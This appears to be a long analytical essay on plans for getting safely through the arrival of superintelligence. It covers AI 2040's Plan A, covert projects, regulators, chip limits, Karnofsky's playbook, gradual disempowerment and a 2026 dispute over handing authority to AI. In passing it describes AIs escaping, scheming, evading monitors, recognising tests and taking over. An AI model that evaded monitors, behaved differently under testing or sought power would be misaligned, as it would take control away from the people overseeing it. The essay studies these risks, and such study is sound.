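One commenter argued that restricting giant data centres can't save humanity if researchers can still publish an algorithm that makes AI superhuman on modest hardware. The commenter would allow only researchers with security clearances to learn about advanced AI, and would make sharing that knowledge a serious crime. The United States has long restricted what experts may publish about military radar and nuclear weapons.

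Plan A does include measures to slow research on algorithms. Companies would have to publish their discoveries, so they would gain less from them and should invest less in research. Regulators would also steer companies towards improvements that are hard for others to copy, such as software designed for particular hardware or enormous collections of training tasks. Another reader estimated that about 90% of progress in algorithms depends on having a lot of computing power, which would leave little for someone with a few chips to exploit.

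The AI Futures Project answered that banning researchers from sharing ideas would make it harder for the public to judge how dangerous AI is. Secrecy also might not protect the deal, because if American and Chinese officials watched each other's laboratories, as the commenter proposed, both governments would learn of any extremely efficient algorithm and each could run it in secret.

Kokotajlo adds that if a covert project could reach superintelligence in two years with very few chips, today's companies could probably do it in a few months with their giant data centres. Anyone who fears the covert project should therefore fear the present race even more. That is a good reason to want some agreement soon, but it doesn't make this agreement any better at stopping a covert project with an algorithm that needs few chips.

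Public research would also help the covert project directly, since that project would receive every published discovery on the same day as the legitimate companies. Kokotajlo answers that countries can adjust the pace of the open projects to keep them ahead. A covert project that gets most of its ideas from the open projects will also slow down when they do.

This works better if publication discourages research. Several readers doubted that it would, because the first company to use a discovery still has an advantage over its imitators. According to a commenter who quoted a podcast, Romeo Dean, a co-author, has since agreed that most of the slowdown in algorithmic progress has to come from regulation, because transparency can't be relied on to slow it enough.

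Two other objections have weaker answers. Published discoveries might make existing open-weight models dangerous, even if companies kept all their new weights secret. And nobody can make a published discovery secret again, which conflicts with AI 2040's principle that progress should be reversible.

### Evidence still needs a judge

Monitoring can show that a company has trained a new kind of model, but people still have to decide whether the model is dangerous. Kokotajlo worries most that a regulator will approve a dangerous AI because it believes the AI is safe. This is most likely in the early years, when regulators have the least experience.

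Suppose a Chinese company develops a way for AIs to keep learning on the job, which makes them much more capable but breaks many existing alignment methods. The work log is public, so the whole world soon knows about it. The Chinese regulator thinks the new method is fine, but the American government doesn't. America can complain, threaten tariffs or, as a last resort, destroy China's new data centres, though it would expect to lose its own.

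*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the countries have no agreed way to settle such a dispute before it reaches that point, and asks whether the plan is for a "regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis". It adds that decisions that reflect each side's bargaining power won't necessarily be wise. Kokotajlo hopes that a more formal process, run by technical experts, will develop over time. The countries would do better to agree on one at the start, because the threat of the last resort becomes less believable as the economy grows more dependent on AI.

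Tom Davidson, who has worked on AI-enabled coups, sees a weakness in this deterrent. A country would probably retaliate against a nuclear attack, but if a rival broke an AI agreement, it might do nothing in order to protect its own economy. Kokotajlo wants destruction to be expensive so that no country uses it over a trade dispute, and thinks a country that feared total defeat would still use it. But he accepts that if an American company made a persuasive case for building superintelligence, other countries might just hope it was right. The deterrent is therefore weakest when a safety case is convincing but wrong.

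Regulators may also be too busy to respond in time. One commenter imagines that an Indian company publishes a vague paper about making its AI smoother to use. Academics suspect that the AI has also become more intelligent, and write to the American regulator. The regulator's 200 staff are also handling complaints about a biased European model and an ocean data centre that harms fish. By the time they respond, other companies have copied the method. A month later, signs emerge that the method makes models more likely to scheme, and the president has to threaten war over a small change in a test score. The commenter doubts that this kind of regulation could slow progress by more than half.

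Kokotajlo's general reply is that regulators would have more information and more time than under any other plan that ends in superintelligence. Rival companies would have a reason to expose each other's mistakes, as opposing lawyers do. These are real advantages, and AI assistants could deal with many of the complaints. But good tools for reading models may come late. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog cited a July 2026 Anthropic study that found less than a tenth of a model's activity could be inspected this way. Another reader noted that the plan gives figures for how reliably inspectors can verify chips but none for how much forbidden research a company could hide in its published logs.

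### Limiting chips instead

The Indian example supports regulating chips and factories, because officials can count physical objects. Davidson proposes a version of the plan that stops the construction of new data centres but lets algorithms improve. If the deal collapsed, nobody would have a huge stock of new chips ready for a race, and building them would take time. A contributor to *AI 2040* prefers a similar version, which readers call Plan A*, and thinks heavy restrictions on chip supply alone could often gain 15 to 30 years.

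Kokotajlo considers Davidson's proposal very reasonable but gives several reasons for preferring the original. Countries can't uninvent an algorithm the way they can destroy chips. New kinds of AI are also more likely to break alignment methods than larger versions of familiar ones. Finally, extra computing would help to offset the alignment tax. Suppose the safest design needs ten times as much computing as the most efficient one. If the world's computing power grows tenfold in two years, developers who switch to the safe design can be back at their original level of capability by then. Without that growth, they would have to run it at a tenth of the scale.

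The choice depends on whether the deal is more likely to collapse or to be evaded by a covert project. Davidson's version makes a collapse less dangerous, but its faster progress in algorithms would help a covert project that has few chips. The original plan reduces that danger only if regulators can slow algorithms down. That looks hard, so restricting new chips as well seems safer than relying on either limit alone, though it would mean slower economic growth and less computing for safety research.

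### Plan S

Kokotajlo accepts that a complete halt to new models might be even better than Plan A, and would probably switch to it if countries could make agreements that lasted for decades. The main objection is that the halt would eventually end, perhaps after little progress on alignment. Two of the group's war games ended roughly this way. The players severely restricted computing but had no public research, and they learned little about alignment because few people could work with capable AIs. A new government then removed the limits, and misaligned AIs took over.

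AI 2040's version of Plan S also has its own flaw. It lets companies build more data centres to run existing models, so there could be far more computing power available when the halt ended. One commenter suggested destroying many of the chips, the factories that make them and the machines those factories need, and dispersing the teams that know how to build them. Restarting the race would then take 10 to 20 years, which would give governments time to negotiate again.

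The AI Futures Project called this plausibly as good as Plan A or better, but worried that a covert project with 100,000 chips would matter much more in a world that had given up advanced computing. The commenter replied that countries frightened enough to destroy their own factories probably wouldn't run such a project, and that spies would probably find it if they did. Its chips might also wear out after about five years. An AI would have more trouble taking over a world without large data centres and robot factories, because there would be less for it to seize.

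Readers also disagreed about what people would do with a longer halt. One hoped for technologies that would make people more intelligent, so that wiser people could decide whether to build superintelligence. Kokotajlo doubted that such technologies could change the whole population in less than about 40 years, and noted that many very intelligent people already work on building superintelligence. Another reader expected the world to become more peaceful and democratic over a century, as Europe has since 1926. Anyone who expects this and thinks a halt could last has good reason to prefer Plan S.

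### Could it happen?

Kokotajlo admits that several parts of the plan seem unlikely, especially total research transparency. But what is politically possible can change quickly. The same American administration that had rejected most AI regulation made Anthropic withdraw its models in June 2026, though that was far easier than opening every American training run to China. In several of the group's ordinary war games, America and China agreed to shut down their data centres, usually after an AI had escaped and often too late. A plan examined in advance might help governments act earlier.

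A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog thinks Plan A overlooks an obvious political possibility. If voters fear AI and dislike the companies that make it, candidates may compete to offer the simplest solution, and the government may take the companies over. The reader doubts that a government convinced of the danger would leave superintelligence in private hands. A takeover might make a deal easier to enforce, but it would also give the president more power, which Plan A tries hard to avoid. On the project's EA Forum thread, another reader suspects that much of the text is too strange to persuade policymakers. Kokotajlo partly regrets describing the far future in such detail.

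Influenced by criticism from Richard Ngo, Kokotajlo has also changed the proposed order, so that America would regulate its own companies first and then ask China to match it. Many Americans already want stricter rules, whatever China does, and an American government that had made real sacrifices at home would be more credible in negotiations. The rules would also give America some protection if a breakthrough came before the talks ended.

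One such rule would require the leading companies to use 80% of their computing power to serve customers and 20% for research and training. At present about half may go to research. Kokotajlo guesses that the rule would slow AI progress by 25% to 50%, and that China would gain only a little ground, because so much Chinese progress comes from copying American ideas. Officials could enforce the rule without understanding the research, and America could adopt it without waiting for a treaty.

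## Objections to end-to-end plans

America could adopt that rule alone, but most of Plan A requires several difficult things to go right in sequence. Every other complete success story does too, so critics can object that such plans are too improbable to be useful.

### Multiplying the steps

Suppose that solution, adoption and prevention each have a 60% chance of success. If they are independent, the chance that all three succeed is

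0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 22%

They probably aren't independent. A world with capable governments and cautious companies is likely to do well on every link, and a careless world is likely to do badly on every link. Suppose half of all possible worlds are competent, with a 90% chance on each link, and the other half have only a 30% chance. Each link still has a 60% chance overall, but the chance that all three succeed is now

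½ × 0.9³ + ½ × 0.3³ ≈ 38%

The total is higher because each success is evidence that the world is competent. If the first step succeeds, the chance for the second rises from 60% to 75%, and if that succeeds too, the chance for the third rises to 84%. Multiplying 0.6 × 0.75 × 0.84 again gives about 38%. One should therefore multiply each step's chance given that the earlier steps have succeeded. Someone who estimates every step from today's position will be too pessimistic if success in one makes success in the next more likely. But early success can also lower the later chances. If people think alignment is solved, governments may see less need for controls, and chances of 60%, 50% and 40% would multiply to only 12%.

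A critic can make almost any plan look hopeless by dividing it into more steps. If each step has a 90% chance of success, a plan with ten steps has a 35% chance and a plan with twenty has a 12% chance. The same trick can make stories of catastrophe look unlikely, because in them an AI has to acquire bad aims, pass its tests, evade its monitors and defeat everyone who resists.

Planners can improve the odds by keeping several routes open. Prevention might come from an international agreement, from a leader that outraces its rivals, or from strong defences. If each of these has an independent 30% chance, the chance that at least one works is

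1 − 0.7³ ≈ 66%

A common cause of failure lowers the chance that at least one route works. If each route has a 50% chance of working in competent worlds and a 10% chance in the others, the chance that at least one works falls to 57%, still nearly twice the chance of any single route. Spreading effort over three routes may also weaken each of them. If the routes are independent, spreading effort is still worthwhile as long as each keeps more than about an 11% chance of working.

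Some routes obstruct each other. For example, a project that prepares a pivotal act gives foreign governments a reason to refuse an agreement, so people may have to choose between the two.

### A playbook instead of a plan

Holden Karnofsky has written several success stories, but he argued in 2023 that a playbook was more useful than a plan. A plan suggests that people will almost certainly fail unless they reach several goals they wouldn't reach by default. A playbook is a set of measures that can each improve the odds, even without the others.

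Karnofsky divides the problem into two phases. In the first, the initial alignment problem, developers have to build AI that is both safe and very powerful, at roughly human level. This might turn out to be trivial or extremely hard. In the second, the deployment problem, people have to stop anyone from deploying dangerous AI and keep AI aligned as it passes human level. Karnofsky hopes that careful developers, helped by aligned AIs, will come to outnumber the careless ones and hold them back.

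| Measure | What modest progress could do | What great success could do | Main worry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | Make training feedback more accurate, or catch one model deceiving people | Provide a cheap method that works far above human level | AI may become too capable before safe AIs can help |
| Standards and monitoring | Make careless development inconvenient and embarrassing | Become law, which powerful governments also enforce abroad | Companies may evade the rules, or only careful ones may slow down |
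| A successful, careful AI company | Pay for safety research and set practices that others copy | Spend a lead of several months on automated safety research | It may speed up the race, and outsiders can't be sure of its leaders |
| Information security | Make stealing a model slow and unreliable | Contain even a misaligned AI somewhat more capable than people | The best attackers may get in anyway |

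Karnofsky considers helping an AI company the riskiest of these. He discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president, who owned shares in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

The hopes for standards have partly come true. Karnofsky expected that once several leading companies adopted a voluntary standard, the others would look odd without one, and governments would later copy it. Safety policies spread this way, and California wrote them into law. But the leading companies then weakened their promises to pause, which were the most demanding part of the policies.

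Karnofsky also argues that people could avoid an AI takeover in a future with "minimal dignity", in which the field of AI safety barely grows and makes no surprising discoveries. Karnofsky puts the chance of this above 10%. Developers might be lucky and have training feedback accurate enough that their AIs rarely gain by deceiving anyone. They might add simple checks, such as AI watchdogs that argue that other AIs are dangerous, with people examining a random sample of the arguments in depth. Aligned AIs could then greatly outnumber misaligned ones. Safety research wouldn't have to keep pace with capability forever, because one cheap and general alignment method, or one undeniable demonstration of danger, might be enough to change what everyone does. Karnofsky adds that successful projects often look chaotic up close, and cites the eradication of smallpox as a success.

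This is a good argument against despair, but a chance of just over 10% would still leave failure far more likely than success. Some of the luck also hasn't materialised. Karnofsky hoped that modest progress in adversarial training would produce AIs that couldn't tell a fake opportunity for takeover from a real one, but recent models have become better at recognising tests.

The playbook also makes it easy to overlook how much the measures depend on each other. If success requires three measures to work, raising one measure's chance by ten percentage points adds about eight points to the chance of overall success when the other two have a 90% chance each, but less than half a point when they have a 20% chance each. Karnofsky advises most people to choose whichever work suits them, which is sensible for an individual. But somebody also has to look for the measure that everyone else is neglecting,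 as Karnofsky did in 2023 by pointing to standards and security.

### Capability without wisdom

Wei Dai, who collected the success stories of 2019, replied that the playbook leaves out another way to fail. An aligned AI of about human level might speed up capability research much more than it speeds up work on aligning the next generation or on helping people and AIs cooperate. People's ability to make serious mistakes would then grow faster than their wisdom to avoid them. Dai therefore wants research on making AIs better at philosophy. Karnofsky agreed that this was a major concern and thought adapted versions of the four measures could help.

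Another participant doubted that wars and crime come from a lack of wisdom. They argued that people fight because they believe they are competing for limited resources, so making everyone richer and finding deals that benefit both sides would help more. Dai answered that Russia and Ukraine have shrinking populations and plenty of natural resources, and that the risk of war over Taiwan has grown since 1980 despite far more trade.

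The evidence from AI research supports Dai's narrower point, since AIs are much better at alignment problems with a measurable score than at judging safety proposals. Slowing capability research would give judgement more time to catch up. In the playbook, the slowdown would have to come mainly from standards.

### Why write the plan down?

People who prefer complete plans can reply that a list of measures may contain contradictions that nobody notices until someone puts the measures in order. For example, Karnofsky's careful company needs a lead of several months, but standards may slow careful companies more than careless ones. The two measures are compatible only if the standards bind the company's rivals before its lead runs out, and anyone writing a complete plan has to specify when that happens. *AI 2040* described both the publication of research and a covert project in detail, so its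 critics could point out that publishing research would help a covert project.

In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz finds the same gap in the AI companies' thinking. Their leaders mostly know that people don't want AI to take charge, but have no better proposal and hope to work one out later with the help of wiser AIs. Mowshowitz calls this "The Plan is No Plan", and the only less bad alternative he can think of is not building superintelligence.

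In OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, Dean Ball, the company's head of strategic futures, gives another reason to think about the destination. People with no long-term future in mind could decide wisely at every step and still end up in a future they dislike. Ball, expressing a personal view, thinks the technology industry has many hopeful visions of its inventions but none of how its institutions will work.

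### Losing influence without a takeover

A complete plan can also aim for the wrong outcome. Jones, of BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses, argues that three large problems would remain even if alignment were perfect. The first is competition that keeps developers from using a safe method, which is a failure of adoption. The other two could remain even if a technical solution were found, every frontier developer adopted it, and unaligned AI were prevented. Whoever controls the most advanced AI could dominate everyone else, and people whose work nobody needed would have no bargaining power.

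A universal basic income is the usual answer to the loss of work, but Jones asks why a government would keep paying citizens who gave it nothing in return. Countries that get their income from natural resources rather than their people's work tend to have poor institutions and high inequality. It would also be hard to persuade the United States to share huge amounts of wealth with Russia and China. These objections apply to the dividend in *AI 2040*, however large it is. Giving everyone the model weights wouldn't make people equal either, because whoever had the most computing power would gain the most from them.

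*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) explains how people could lose control without any AI trying to take it. Economies, states and cultures serve human interests fairly well today, partly because people vote and choose what to buy. A less obvious reason is that these systems need people. Companies need staff and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas need people to spread them. If AI can fill all these roles better and more cheaply, the systems will no longer need people, and people's votes and purchases will have less influence over them.

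In the economy, a company that insists on human approval for every decision loses business to one that doesn't. As wages fall, companies have less reason to make what people want. This could happen even as people got richer. If human incomes grew tenfold while the economy grew a thousandfold, people could buy ten times as much, but their share of the economy would fall to a hundredth of what it had been. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AI businesses outbid people for land and energy until some people can't afford necessities.

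States would change in a similar way. Governments funded by oil revenue can be less responsive to their citizens, and so could a government funded by taxes from AI companies. With AIs in its army and police, it would also no longer depend on people who might refuse orders.

An ideology that ruins its followers usually declines with them, but one that AIs spread could survive the harm it did to people. Kulveit and colleagues give a small early example. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes behaved as a volatile character called Sydney. Users posted their conversations, which became training data, and a few lines of prompting could later bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies.

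Using one of the three systems to correct another can move the problem instead of solving it, which Kulveit and colleagues call shifting the burden. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, this replaces their lost wages, but people now depend on a state that no longer depends on them. Aligning each AI with its owner doesn't solve the problem either, because every AI could do what its owner asked and the combined result could still be something nobody wanted.

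Kulveit and colleagues write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual human disempowerment, but they suggest where to start. Governments could measure how many major corporate decisions AIs make, and whether laws are becoming too complex for people to follow. They could also require human oversight of critical decisions and tax AI revenue to support human work. People could have AI delegates that argue for their interests at the speed of other AIs. Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI's influence to be mostly stopgaps. The more a rule reduces profits, the stronger the incentive to evade it, and countries that limit AI may become less competitive than those that don't.

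The argument is convincing about the incentives but less so about whether the loss would be permanent. As long as voters control a government that can enforce its laws, they can reverse the change, and honest AIs could warn them early. A verified limit on AI development would also weaken the competition between countries that drives much of the process. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) examines the scenario as part of a critique of gradual accounts of AI risk. Even so, a success story that ends when the danger of takeover has passed should explain what would keep people from gradually losing their influence afterwards.

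### Whose wishes an aligned AI follows

An AI that does what its developers or users intend is aligned in the sense most success stories require, but this definition doesn't specify whose intentions count. Jones notes that such an AI could work well for its creators and badly for the rest of the world. In the worst case, its owners could use it to stage a coup.

One commenter on Jones's essay suggests that a well-meaning winner of the race could set up an online council in which everybody votes on what the AI should do. But the council would have power only as long as the people who controlled the AI obeyed it.

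Another commenter divides the problem into four parts. People need a fair way to settle conflicting interests, and a way to keep malicious or irresponsible people from seizing the AI. They also need good reasons to trust that both arrangements will last, and enough support from powerful groups to set the system up. The last need can conflict with the first, since powerful groups may join only if they get more than a fair share. A reader called this approach too idealistic, arguing that a government will probably seize control of any AI project once it understands what the project can do. The commenter replied that the government would still have to weigh opposing concerns, keep control of the AI and win some support from society.

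Developers could instead try to align AI with human values in general, so that it wouldn't depend on its owners' good intentions. But somebody would have to choose those values, including on questions philosophers still dispute, such as how much the interests of people who don't yet exist should count. Letting people vote on everything might not settle the matter, because AI could also influence what voters want. For this reason, Kulveit and colleagues doubt that direct democracy would necessarily serve people better in the long run.

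### The dispute of November 2026

In late November 2026, AI companies argued publicly about how much authority people should ever give to AI. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026, Axios) reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand authority to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. Their reasoning is that once AI can prevent disasters or cure diseases demonstrably better than any person, refusing to let it decide would be irrational or even unethical.

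The report also collected past remarks by Amodei. In February, he said of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. His 2024 essay described a possible economy in which AIs would distribute resources according to what they thought made sense to reward in people. But he also said that people would want to stay in charge of many things even if they made worse decisions. Anthropic told Axios that its chief executive had often argued for human control and that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

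Amodei rejected the Axios report the same day. He called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, and said that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). He argued that even if an autocracy or an AI government made faster decisions than a democracy, that wouldn't justify giving up self-determination. He also said the report had confused AI governing society with AI completing a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Axios stood by its reporting.

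Observers disagreed about the denial. Mowshowitz found it consistent with Amodei's earlier public statements. In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, Williams (2026) thinks that Amodei's writing reasonably suggests support for a handover and that other Anthropic leaders have been much more explicit. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* noted that Amodei had not addressed the earlier remarks. The report and the denial could both be accurate, since a chief executive can sincerely reject a view that is common among the staff.

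Rival executives supported human control. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society, and Altman called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". Amodei accused unnamed rivals of using such phrases for commercial and political advantage while building much the same products. Ball told Axios that expecting a handover is extremely common in AI safety circles, though not everyone who expects one thinks it would be good. In a lecture reported in The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), Ball said that people in the industry expect a handover because they think it is inevitable.

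Amodei's distinction between governing and doing a task works well for driving a car but is less clear for drafting a law, choosing which companies get loans or advising a president during a crisis. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, giving AI enough tasks of this kind could amount to government by AI without anyone having voted for it. Competition could push even people who oppose that outcome towards it. Amodei has said, for example, that democracies may eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deploy them first.

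The distinction is especially hard to apply to AI development. Amodei wrote that Anthropic doesn't expect it to be safe for Claude to build successive frontier models without meaningful human supervision, but did not say where the limit should be. According to The Straits Times, Anthropic's share prospectus says that each version of Claude directly accelerates work on the next, and that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its code in September.

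Several success stories rely on handing some control to AIs. Greenblatt and Larsen would let AIs run AI development and make strategic decisions, while *AI 2040* would give them the final say over a few dangerous powers. Such a plan should specify which decisions the AIs would make, who would have to approve the handover, and how people could reverse it. Reversing it would require people who still knew how to do the work, so a government that let AI run its electricity grid would need to keep training engineers.
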